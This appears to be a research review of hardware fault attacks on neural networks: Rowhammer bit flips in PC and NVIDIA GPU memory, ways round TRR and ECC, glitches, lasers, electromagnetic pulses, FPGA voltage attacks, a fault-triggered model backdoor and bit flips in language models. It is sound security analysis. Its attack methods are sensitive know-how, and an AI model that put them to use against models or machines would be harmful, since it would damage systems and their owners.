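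Unintended flips reduced the damage, a result that Yao and colleagues found surprising and did not explain. One likely reason is that the search chooses each bit for its effect on a model that already contains the earlier flips. An unplanned flip can push the outputs in the opposite direction, much as flipping the sign bit of weight C in the earlier example would have lowered the loss. Unplanned flips also tend to land near the planned ones, often in the same layer, and Galil and colleagues found that two flips in one kernel can partly cancel each other. But random flips barely affect an intact quantised model, so it is unclear how much a few would weaken an attack.

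### What the attack achieved

Yao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network and dataset, using four datasets: photographs in ten classes, photographs in 1,000 classes, pictures of clothing and spoken commands. All the models had 8-bit weights. Between 2 and 24 flips brought each of them down to about the level of guessing or below. These are some of the results:

| Network and test | Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips |
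|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, clothing | 0.65 million | 90.20% | 10.00% | 3 |
| VGG-13, spoken commands | 133 million | 96.38% | 3.25% | 7 |
| ResNet-20, ten classes | 0.27 million | 90.70% | 10.92% | 21 |
| VGG-11, ten classes | 132 million | 89.40% | 10.27% | 3 |
| MobileNet-V2, 1,000 classes | 2.1 million | 72.01% | 0.19% | 2 |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 classes | 11 million | 69.52% | 0.19% | 24 |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | 23 million | 75.56% | 0.17% | 23 |

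The number of weights in a network poorly predicted how many flips it could withstand. All the ResNets needed more than 20 flips, which Yao and colleagues tentatively attributed to the connections that skip layers.

On the real machine, the final stage took less than ten minutes for every combination. Sets of 13, 18 and 20 flips in VGG-16 took 66, 82 and 96 seconds, or about five seconds per flip. These times exclude the hours spent mapping the flippable cells.

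In their physical attack, Yao and colleagues could use only bits that their memory could flip. They needed at least 24 flips for ResNet-18 and 23 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, about twice as many as Rakin and colleagues had needed in simulation. The two groups' models and search methods were not identical, but physical limits probably account for much of the difference.

### When the assumptions fail

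The memory in this experiment made the attack unusually easy. An operating system manages memory in blocks, commonly of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. It can put a block in many different places, but each bit keeps its position within the block. If 600,000 flippable cells are spread evenly, about 18 are available for each position, and perhaps half of those flip in the right direction. An attacker could therefore match almost any weight bit with a suitable cell.

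To simulate sturdier memory, Yao and colleagues repeated the search on four ten-class models using only 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the flippable cells. At 0.1%, about 600 cells remained, covering fewer than 2% of the positions. With those cells, the attack still succeeded against AlexNet and VGG-11 but no longer reduced VGG-16 to guessing. Against ResNet-20, it fell slightly short at 1%, leaving 15.75% accuracy, and failed at 0.1%.

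ResNet-20 was the hardest target because it is small. The attack flipped at most one bit per block, and ResNet-20's 270,000 weights fill only about 66 blocks, whereas VGG-11's fill more than 30,000. A larger model gives the attacker more bits to choose from when the best ones can't be flipped.

A physical test gave a similar result. When Yao and colleagues hammered only one of the neighbouring rows, they found 3,344 flippable cells instead of about 600,000. Those cells were enough to ruin AlexNet with seven flips and VGG-11 with six, but not enough to ruin VGG-16 or ResNet-20.

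Frigo and colleagues found no Rowhammer defence in the memory controllers of the consumer DDR3 systems they examined. Newer DDR4 and DDR5 modules have TRR, which an attacker would first have to defeat, and the speed of the DDR3 experiment is a poor guide to how long that would take.

The attacker and the model's owner must also be able to read the same weight file. Their programs then share the operating system's cached copy, so the attacker can influence where it is stored in memory and damage the data that the model uses. This is plausible on a machine where several users run the same public model, but less likely in a cloud where each customer has a separate virtual machine and private files. If a service has already copied the weights into its own working memory, changes to the shared copy won't affect it until it loads the file again.

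The flips disappear when the machine restarts, but the weak cells remain in the same places. Yao and colleagues found that a restart often reversed the direction in which a cell appeared to flip, because the memory controller scrambles data with a random value set at startup. Rechecking the relevant cells took a few minutes, so an attacker who still had access could repeat the attack without mapping the memory from scratch.

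Later work suggests that five seconds per flip was fast. In *Aegis*, a 2023 paper proposing a defence, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip ten bits in a ResNet-32 on a real PC. Each flip took tens or hundreds of seconds, and they estimated that 50 flips would take several hours. They also cited tests on high-quality memory modules in which 24 flips took several hours.

Part of the difference comes from the type of attack. Wang and colleagues were planting a hidden trigger, which required several flips in the same memory block, and the operating system had to move that block between flips. Yao and colleagues flipped only one bit per block. At 100 seconds each, the 24 flips that ruined ResNet-18 would take 40 minutes. If the service reloaded clean weights during that time, the attacker would have to start again.

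## Are the GPUs that run AI models vulnerable?

Yao and colleagues damaged models in the main memory of a PC, but most large models run from a GPU's own memory. Until July 2025, nobody had published a Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Researchers have since flipped bits in five types of NVIDIA card, all with GDDR6 memory, and in 2026 they used such flips to take over the whole computer. The same attacks failed on the few cards with HBM that they tried. HBM is the memory in the data-centre accelerators that run the largest models.

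### Why GPUs looked harder to attack

*GPUHammer* (Lin et al.), which presents the first of these attacks, explains why it is hard to hammer the right rows fast enough on a GPU.

The attacker has to know which addresses lead to neighbouring rows, and NVIDIA keeps that layout secret. A PC's administrator can look up where a program's data sits in physical memory, but on NVIDIA's GPUs even administrators cannot. Reads are also slower, at about 300 nanoseconds, roughly four times as long as on a CPU, because designers optimise GPUs for total data moved rather than the speed of a single request. The attacker also has less time, because the card in the experiment refreshed all its rows about every 22 milliseconds, compared with 32 or 64 in a PC. The memory chips also contain an undisclosed defence similar to TRR.

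A GPU can largely make up for slow memory access by running thousands of threads, or streams of instructions, at once. One thread reached about a fifth of the maximum rate of some 500,000 activations between refreshes, and many threads together came close to the maximum. Lin and colleagues used small differences in access time to work out which addresses share a section of memory. They got past the built-in defence with decoy rows, as Frigo and colleagues had done on PCs.

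The GPU's memory cells were hardly more resistant to flipping than a PC's. The weakest one flipped after about 12,300 activations of a single row, while Kim and colleagues had measured 10,000 per hammered row for newer DDR4. Most of the GPUs' protection had come from secrecy and slow access.

### What one flip did in GPUHammer

Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. They hammered four of its banks, which are separately controlled sections of the memory, for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips. The four banks hold about half a gigabyte, so at that rate this method could flip nearly 800 cells across the whole card.

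They then used the flips, on real hardware, against five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. The test was ImageNet, where random guessing scores 0.1%. One of the eight flips had these effects:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG-16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
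| Inception-V3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

Each figure is the worst result of 50 attempts, which took about 30 minutes per model. For each attempt, the team shifted the model in memory by a random distance so that the weak cell fell on a different weight. Averaged over the five models, the relative accuracy drop reached 20% after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the weights or search for the most harmful one. This fits the simulations by Hong and colleagues, in which about half the weights of a typical floating-point model were vulnerable.

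The position of the flip within the weight mattered much more. The team tried four weak cells. Two lined up with the top exponent bit, and either one could ruin all five models. The other two lined up with fraction bits and did almost no damage. Shifting the model in memory can't make a harmless cell harmful, because 16-bit weights start at every second byte, so a given cell always holds the same bit position of a weight. With 32-bit weights, none of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit, so the attack had little effect, although Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search would find one that did. They did not attack 8-bit weights. Eight weak cells would rarely be enough for that, because Yao and colleagues needed between 2 and 24 carefully chosen flips.

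The experiment also depended on how the victim used the GPU. ECC was off, and the attacker and the victim took turns using the card in short time slices while both kept their data in memory. The attacker relied on a popular memory manager that quickly reuses freed memory to get part of the model stored in a weak cell. Lin and colleagues left NVIDIA's standard memory manager, which waits longer before reusing freed memory, for later work.

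The steering happens when the victim's program requests memory, so an attacker would probably get far fewer than 50 attempts against a service that loads its model once and runs it for weeks. An attacker who can't query the model would also find it hard to tell which attempt had worked.

Lin and colleagues expect two NVIDIA features to stop one customer from using this attack to damage another's model. Multi-Instance GPU divides a card's memory so that different customers never have data in the same bank, and confidential computing mode gives each customer at least one whole GPU.

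### From damaged weights to control of the machine

In April 2026, three groups of researchers published attacks on GPU page tables instead of model weights. A GPU uses a page table to translate the addresses in a program into locations in physical memory. The table also keeps programs apart, since a program can reach only the locations listed in its own table. But the table is stored in GPU memory, where a bit flip can change an entry. If the changed entry points to part of the table itself, the attacker's program can rewrite the table and reach everything in the GPU's memory, including other people's models.

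Hu, Brown and colleagues extended the attack to the computer's main memory in *GDDRHammer*. Entries in the GPU's map can also refer to main memory, so a program that can rewrite the map can read and change all of main memory. The attack took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials on a real machine, not counting the earlier search for suitable bit flips.

The group also tested 25 cards for six hours each to see how common the problem is. Of 17 RTX A6000s, 16 had bit flips, with an average of 1,032 per gigabyte, so the single card in the GPUHammer experiment was not unusual. None of eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, from NVIDIA's next generation, had any. The counts were higher than GPUHammer's mainly because the group hammered the rows on both sides of the target, which Lin and colleagues had not managed to do. On one A6000, the new method found 379 flips in four banks where theirs found 11.

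*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, showed that a second kind of card is vulnerable, the RTX 3060, a common desktop graphics card. The attack again turned one suitable bit flip into access to all GPU and main memory. Tom's Hardware reports that the team found 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000 (*New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system through Nvidia's*).

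Both attacks reach main memory only if the computer's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can use. Default BIOS settings leave it disabled, according to Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

The third attack works even with the IOMMU on. In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues took over the memory of an RTX A6000, then corrupted data that the GPU is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver, the software that manages the card, treats as safe. This gave an ordinary program a root shell, with full administrator control of the computer. Gururaj Saileshwar, who worked on both GPUHammer and GPUBreach, explains in The Hacker News' *New GPUBreach Attack Enables Full CPU* (2026) that the last step exploits memory-safety bugs in the driver. NVIDIA could fix such bugs with an update, but the weak memory cells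 would remain in the card.

These attacks put many more models at risk than GPUHammer did. GPUHammer needed a weak cell that lined up with a critical bit, a floating-point model, and a victim who shared the card at the right moment. An attacker who controls GPU memory can set any weight of any model on the card to any value. Neither quantisation nor the scarcity of weak cells protects against this. With root access, the attacker could also change the model's file on disk, so that the damaged model would load again after a restart.

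A single malicious program on one person's workstation is also enough, so the GPU doesn't need to serve several customers. Lin and colleagues also copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory and, in another test, reduced image classifiers to 0% accuracy by altering library code. An attacker with this much control can do many things besides degrade a model, and may well profit more from stealing it.

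All three groups assumed that ECC was off, which is the usual setting on these cards because ECC uses some memory and slows the GPU. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out RTX A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default.

### How ECC repairs one flip and misses three

The usual kind of ECC corrects one flipped bit in a block of data and detects two. The simplest code with this property stores every bit four times, so that a 0 becomes 0000 and a 1 becomes 1111. When the memory reads any other pattern, it searches for the valid one that differs in the fewest bits.

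| Flips in a stored 0000 | Pattern | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, which differs in only one place |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close |
| Three | 0111 | Changes it to 1111, the wrong value, and counts this as a repair |

Practical codes need far fewer extra bits, but any two valid patterns still differ in at least four places. NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, inferred from experiments that the company's GDDR6 workstation cards add 8 check bits to every 128 bits of data, which can hold eight 16-bit weights. The card can detect but not repair two flips within the same 128 bits. Three flips can corrupt the data without the card detecting it.

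GPUHammer found about 16 flips per gigabyte, or roughly one in every 540 million bits. At that density, two flips almost never land in the same block, so ECC would have repaired nearly all of them. ECC also stopped the three attacks of April 2026.

### How GPUThor got past ECC

GPUThor became public in August 2026 and was presented at a security conference in November. It flips far more bits than earlier GPU attacks because it uses its activations more efficiently. The earlier attacks activated decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage, so most of their activations were wasted. Blacksmith had already shown that activating some rows more often than others works better on PCs. Copying this method directly to a GPU fails because the GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into a single access.

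Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that the chips' built-in defence acts less often than earlier work had assumed. Together, these findings let them hammer the important rows about 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer had.

They tested four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, hammering four banks on each for a day per bank, with ECC off. Double and triple flips are those that fell within the same 128 bits:

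| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips found | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

Papers on the earlier attacks reported 16 flips per gigabyte (GPUHammer), 18 (GeForge), 45 (GPUBreach) and 758 (GDDRHammer, in four banks of one card) on the RTX A6000. With ECC off, GPUThor also cut the time needed to find a usable flip and take full control of the computer on the A6000, from about 22 hours with GPUHammer's hammering method to just over a minute.

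The new counts suggest that GPU memory with ECC off has enough weak cells for the kind of attack that Yao and colleagues used to ruin 8-bit quantised models in DDR3 memory. About one bit in 75,000 can flip on the A6000 and about one in 23,000 on the A5000, compared with one in 57,000 in the DDR3 memory. Lin and colleagues did not try such an attack, because they aimed GPUThor at page tables.

The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three GPUs from a cloud company that did not offer the option. In four banks of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that it missed.

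A detected error stops every program on the card, which then needs a reset. An attacker could cause about one of these errors an hour. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected, and Nvidia workstation GPUs are firmly* (2026) gives a rate of one every two hours, but the paper reports 23.5 in a day of hammering. If each recovery takes around 20 minutes, as it can in a cloud, the GPU would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. After each error, the card replaces the failing row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. At the ninth error, which came within 18 hours, the card marked itself as defective.

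These crashes are not capability depletion. The undetected triple bit flip was more dangerous because the card treated it as a single error, "corrected" a fourth bit that had been right, and let the program continue. Lin and colleagues used this to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled.

Even the detected errors were useful to an attacker. The GPU keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error, and in that time the attacker's program can use a corrupted page table. Twenty-six of the 94 detected errors were suitable for this. This version of the attack works only if the IOMMU is off. Finding suitable flips without setting off the card's repair mechanism took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

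### Whether a model has lost accuracy with ECC on

The GPUThor experiments crashed a GPU and took over a computer while ECC was on. They did not measure a model's accuracy, so the claim that an attacker could degrade a model despite ECC is an inference.

An attacker with root access can overwrite the weights directly, but damaging them by hammering would be much harder. On the A6000, only one of the 95 errors that ECC failed to repair went undetected, and the other 94 would have stopped the model. To do harm, the undetected error would also have to change a bit that matters. If its four wrong bits fell at random among 16-bit weights, the chance that at least one hit a top exponent bit would be about 23%, and that bit would still have to flip from 0 to 1. One undetected error is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the A5000, which had two triple flips with ECC off, may be worse. But on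 this evidence, an attacker who hammers a model's weights with ECC on is far more likely to crash the model than to degrade it undetected.

### Which cards have resisted

The published tests cover these NVIDIA cards:

| Card | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips in all five attacks, and in 16 of 17 cards in the largest test |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Flips |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Flips |
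| RTX 3080 (laptop version) | GDDR6 | No flips |
| A10 | GDDR6 | No flips |
| RTX Ada workstation cards, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | No flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | No flips |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips |

Hu and colleagues describe the RTX 6000 Ada's memory as GDDR6X, while the GPUThor paper lists it as GDDR6. Sims's news report, *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, names the Ada generation as vulnerable, but the study it describes found no bit flips on any Ada card.

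A failed attack is weak evidence that a card is safe. In July 2025 the RTX A6000 looked nearly immune, but about a year later researchers found some 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte in the same model of card. The GPUThor team tested one gigabyte of memory on each card that resisted the attack, using methods developed on the vulnerable cards. Lin and colleagues suggest that the resistant cards may use a different version of TRR, which more elaborate hammering might defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all. Some GDDR6X cards also use refresh management, which gives the memory extra time to recharge rows when a bank is very busy.

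HBM is the most important case for AI, and it isn't inherently immune. *GPUHammer* notes that researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 activations. The HBM2e in an A100 has error correction inside the memory chips, which repairs single flips before they reach any program. The attack may therefore have caused flips on the A100 that nobody could observe. It is equally possible that HBM2e has stronger cells or a better defence, and the tests can't show which explanation is right.

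Even if someone finds a way to flip bits in HBM, the consequences may be milder. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder for one attacker to crash everyone's work. GPUThor points out that a triple flip could still go undetected, because these GPUs use ECC of the same strength. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor lists an H100 or any later accelerator among its negative results, so these attacks provide no public evidence about the hardware that runs the newest large models.

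### NVIDIA's response

The GPUHammer team told NVIDIA about its attack in January 2025. That July, NVIDIA published a security notice advising customers to turn on system-level ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. This was sound advice against the attacks known at the time. Lin and colleagues write in *GPUBreach* that NVIDIA also suggested in the notice that GPU generations from Ampere to Blackwell might be affected. When they reported the GPUBreach attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, the company replied that it might update the notice.

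GPUThor showed that this advice was insufficient. The team informed NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and, at the company's request, kept the work secret until 25 August. NVIDIA then issued new guidance, which OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for research, summarised for its members. The guidance recommends ECC together with an IOMMU that actually restricts the GPU, and says that ECC alone is not a complete defence. It also advises customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and choose data-centre products where they need more assurance. The last recommendation is consistent with the test results so far, but not all data-centre cards use HBM. The A10, L4 and L40 use GDDR6, and the only evidence that they resist the attack is that GPUThor failed on the one gigabyte of memory tested on each.

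OSG notes that a driver update alone does not solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips. After the GDDRHammer study, Sims wrote that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research. Since then the attacks have become faster, and the GPUThor team scheduled its code release for 15 November 2026, according to TechRadar.

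## What can be done with physical access or an altered chip?

Rowhammer works only on DRAM and usually requires the attacker to run a program on the target machine. Many devices meet neither condition. A microcontroller, the small computer inside a sensor or a motor controller, typically stores a model's weights in flash memory and runs only its maker's software. An attacker with physical access can instead disturb the chip from outside.

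Security researchers first used such faults against encryption chips and smart cards. *DeepLaser* (2018) ranks the methods by precision. Voltage and clock disturbances are the least precise, electromagnetic pulses can target part of a chip, and lasers can flip single bits. According to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), most early fault attacks on neural networks were only simulated, but researchers have now used all of these methods on real hardware.

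### Voltage and clock glitches

A chip works in steps timed by a clock. In each step, signals travel through the circuits and must settle before the next tick, when the chip stores the result. A clock glitch adds a tick too early. A voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply voltage, which slows the circuits so that even a normal tick comes too soon. Either way, the chip may store a wrong value or skip an instruction. The attacker needs access to the power supply or clock line, and can control when the fault happens much more precisely than where.

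A well-timed glitch in a chip's clock signal can be enough to make a model give the wrong answer. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fukuda and colleagues on softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, which turns the scores for all classes into probabilities. The program did this in a loop, one class at a time. A clock glitch on a real microcontroller ended the loop after the first class and left the others at zero, so the network put every input in the first class. In 2025, Lee and colleagues did the same on an ARM Cortex-M4, a more modern and widely used microcontroller. Each glitch affects only one answer, so the attacker has to repeat it for every input.

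A fault can last longer in a device that keeps learning. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, glitched a real microcontroller running Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards how good each action is in each situation. The simplest version keeps these values in a table and updates one entry after each action:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation)

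α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If a fault makes one entry infinite, the program will rank that action highest whenever it meets that situation. Entries for actions that lead to that situation become infinite too, and no later update can make them finite again. In a traffic simulator, one infinite value in a traffic-light controller's table increased the vehicles' total waiting time 148-fold, although it corrupted less than 4% of the table. Slooff and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the table with a small neural network. Faults during learning could corrupt the network's stored weights, while faults during inference changed only the action chosen at that moment.

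In this experiment, the microcontroller's software signalled to the attackers when the targeted calculation began. A real attacker would lack that signal and would have to work out the timing from other clues and practise on an identical device. Even with the signal, Slooff and colleagues found no voltage glitch that reliably forced the traffic-light controller into a particular action. *BarkBeetle* (2025), a paper on stealing a decision-tree model by glitching a real board, also found the method probabilistic and imprecise, even with the board's glitch detection switched off.

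Some voltage and clock attacks need no physical access, because many processors let software adjust voltage and clock speed to save energy. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) describes attacks that set combinations of the two outside the safe range. Changing these settings normally requires administrator rights, and an attacker who has those could overwrite the weights directly.

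### Electromagnetic pulses and lasers

A small coil just above a chip can produce a magnetic pulse that drives unwanted currents through the wiring below. A laser can cause unwanted currents in a much smaller area by releasing electric charge in the silicon. The attacker has to cut open the chip's package before using a laser.

In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to attack a Cortex-M4 running a network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. They made the processor skip one instruction, which ended the first layer's loop before it had applied all 32 kernels. A laser fault at the first kernel reduced accuracy from 77% to 10%, the level of guessing, without changing the weights. In simulation, skipping nearly half the kernels had little effect, much like pruning. Electromagnetic pulses gave almost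 the same results as the simulation, apart from some that failed or crashed the board. The pulses worked only in an area of 0.2 by 0.1 millimetres on a chip 4 millimetres wide.

In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) used a laser to alter weights as a real microcontroller read them from flash memory. The laser could turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse, so aiming it at the sign bits lowered positive 8-bit weights by 128 steps and left negative ones unchanged. Changing five bits reduced the accuracy of a tiny network that identifies three species of iris from 96% to 30%, about the level of guessing.

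The laser hit the intended bits very reliably, but one beam could reach only a quarter of the weights during an inference. The flash memory kept the correct values, so the laser had to fire again for each new input. Dumont and colleagues present the work as a way for test laboratories to evaluate devices. That use suits the method, which requires a milled-open chip, a laser bench and full knowledge of the model.

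An electromagnetic attack on an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator for vision models, had more lasting effects. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, gave it one pulse per trial and then measured accuracy on 512 ImageNet pictures. They counted four outcomes in 256 trials for each combination of network and timing:

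| Network and time of the pulse | No real change | Small change | Accuracy collapsed | Device failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, during inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, during inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, while idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, while idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, while idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

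In 18% to 31% of trials, a single pulse cut accuracy from over 70% to below 5%, and it stayed there until the team reloaded the model. This is capability depletion in the full sense. A pulse could do this even while the stick was idle, as long as the model was already loaded, so the attacker doesn't need to time it to a particular calculation.

Kučerák and colleagues examined 22 of the collapses in ResNet-50. In 12, the network put every picture in the same class, and some of its scores were stuck at the largest number the device could represent. In the other 10, the scores looked normal but the network used far fewer classes than before. The team couldn't tell whether the pulses had changed weights, instructions or the accelerator's settings.

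These rates apply to one sensitive spot on one stick with its casing removed. The team found that spot through a long search. When they tried 2,750 random positions on an idle device, only three pulses caused a collapse. They did not run an equally long series of trials without pulses to measure how often the stick fails on its own.

Reloading the model repaired every collapse in that experiment, but it may not always work. Hommes and colleagues cite Goswami and colleagues (2025), who used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt weights in the permanent memory of an FPGA board, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. A device attacked this way would load the same corrupted weights after a restart.

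### Attacks between circuits on a shared FPGA

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits a customer can rearrange after manufacture. Some cloud companies rent out FPGAs to speed up neural networks, and researchers have studied what would happen if several customers shared one chip. Each customer would have a separate area, but they would all share a power supply. An attacker can remotely run a circuit that suddenly draws a lot of power, which lowers the voltage for the other customers' circuits and causes the same timing errors as a voltage glitch.

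In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) tested a voltage attack on a real FPGA board running LeNet-5 with 8-bit weights. The attacker knew nothing about the model and could not see its inputs or outputs. A sensor circuit detected which layer was running from small changes in the shared voltage, and a second circuit then caused voltage drops during that layer. The network normally read 96.17% of handwritten digits correctly. The most damaging attack, 4,500 voltage drops aimed at the second convolutional layer, lowered accuracy by only 14%. Voltage drops at random moments lowered it much less.

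In *Deep-Dup*, Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020) caused far more damage with far fewer faults by disturbing the weights on their way into the chip. An FPGA often keeps a model in separate memory and fetches the weights in small packets. A well-timed voltage drop delays one packet, so the receiving circuit reads it twice and misses the next. The network then calculates with some of its weights replaced by copies of their neighbours.

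On a real board, 30 such faults reduced the score of YOLOv2, a model that locates objects in pictures, from 0.428 to 0.06. The attacker didn't know the weights and found the packets to hit by trying many candidates and checking the model's outputs. Each of the 30 rounds took 100 trials, and each trial needed at least one inference of about 0.9 seconds, so the search would have taken at least 45 minutes.

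With full knowledge of the model, *Deep-Dup* needed one fault to reduce MobileNetV2's accuracy on ImageNet from 70.79% to 0.19%. It needed 106 faults for ResNet-18 and 175 for ResNet-50. The search for these targets ran on a simulated copy of the accelerator, and Rakin and colleagues explicitly describe only the results obtained without knowledge of the weights as measurements on the board. For VGG-11, 77 chosen faults reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while 100 random faults barely changed it. *DeepStrike* could target a layer but not particular weights, so it differs from *Deep-Dup* much as random bit flips differ from chosen ones.

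Both experiments used a single board divided between a pretend attacker and a pretend victim. Rakin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that cloud companies did not yet let customers use the same FPGA simultaneously. Without that sharing, an attacker has no other user on the chip to disturb.

A newer attack, *FLARE* (2025), interferes with the FPGA while it loads one customer's design, so that the design ends up in another customer's area. This takes less time than disturbing a running circuit, so it is harder for voltage monitors to catch. The experiment used harmless test circuits and no neural network. Overwriting part of an AI accelerator's circuit would probably stop it working altogether.

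### Malicious peripherals

Computers often let network cards, storage drives and other devices read and write main memory directly, so that the processor doesn't have to copy the data itself. This is called direct memory access. A malicious device plugged into a port that supports it, such as Thunderbolt, could overwrite a model's weights.

Such an attacker could write any value to any memory address the device can reach. The device would still have to find the weights in memory, and a correctly configured IOMMU could block its access to them. Galil and colleagues list this as one way to carry out their sign-bit attack, but they changed the weights in software and did not build such a device.

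### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone secretly adds to a chip during design or manufacture. Its trigger activates the harmful part, called the payload, under a rare condition, such as a particular sequence of data or a certain number of calculations. In an AI accelerator, the payload could change weights as they arrive or force the results of some multiplications to zero. Because the trigger stays inactive during ordinary tests, the chip can pass them and fail much later.

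A Trojan could avoid the main difficulties of glitches and pulses because it could act in the right place at the right moment with no attacker nearby. One altered design could also affect every chip made from it. *AFarePart* (2025) lists malicious vendors, insiders and attackers with physical access among the possible sources of hardware faults in AI accelerators.

Researchers have published Trojan designs for neural-network accelerators, but they have mostly tested them in simulation or on FPGAs, where adding a circuit doesn't require a factory. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a commercial AI chip containing one. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, since a working Trojan would be hard to find, but there is much less evidence for this threat than for glitches or electromagnetic pulses.

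Hommes and colleagues built a related attack in which the dormant part is in the model and a physical fault triggers it. The attacker first tampers with the model so that it behaves normally unless one internal value jumps to 127. An electromagnetic pulse or voltage glitch on a real Cortex-M4 processor then causes that jump, and the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The attack doesn't degrade the model in general, but it shows that fairly cheap equipment can change a single byte predictably.

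### Why embedded devices are the likeliest targets

Delivery robots, drones and roadside cameras may stand unattended in public, unlike servers in a locked and guarded data centre. Owners, mechanics and suppliers also handle vehicles and medical or industrial equipment. Many such devices run the model locally on a small chip, often without the spare hardware needed to compare two results, as *BARE-AI* points out. The model's output can also feed directly into a control system. Kučerák and colleagues list industrial inspection, research vehicles and mobile robots as settings for accelerators like the one they tested.

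But an attacker who can open a device usually has simpler options. If cutting the power would be too obvious, they can make a vision system fail by dirtying its lens or swapping its memory card, which requires no knowledge of chips. Glitches and pulses also take preparation on an identical device, and they damage one machine at a time.

Fault injection makes more sense when the device rejects altered software, because the attack leaves the software and the model's file unchanged. It is also useful to an attacker who has only brief access and wants the failure to come later. The experiment on the idle accelerator is the best evidence for this second use, because one pulse could ruin all the accelerator's answers until the model was reloaded. However, a device that reloads its model at every start would recover when restarted, and none of these experiments attacked a working vehicle, drone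 or medical device. An attacker who only wants sabotage therefore usually has easier methods.

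## Do large language models break in the same way?

Most of the models in the experiments so far classify images or sounds. Large language models generate text and are much bigger. Llama 3.1-8B, which is small for a language model, has 8 billion weights, about 320 times as many as the image network ResNet-50. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) write in *SBFA* that people first assumed this size and redundancy would make language models robust, since a few weights should matter less among billions.

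An early experiment seemed to confirm this. Almalky, Zhou, Angizi and Rakin (2025) adapted the gradient-based search used on image networks but flipped only the sign bits of floating-point weights. After 500 flips, Qwen-1.8B still scored 94% on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

The choice of bits mattered more than the size of the model. When Guo and colleagues ran a similar search that could flip other bits as well as sign bits, 13 simulated flips reduced the same model to 1%. Flipping a sign changes most weights very little because most are close to zero.

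### How an error travels through a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and then gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Each layer adds its result to the existing values and doesn't replace them. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, describe the step roughly like this:

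new values = old values + attention result + feed-forward result

Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. If a flipped bit makes one layer add a huge wrong value to the running sum, that value reaches every later layer. Most language models also rescale the values before each part to keep them at a standard size. When one value is enormous, rescaling shrinks all the others almost to zero.

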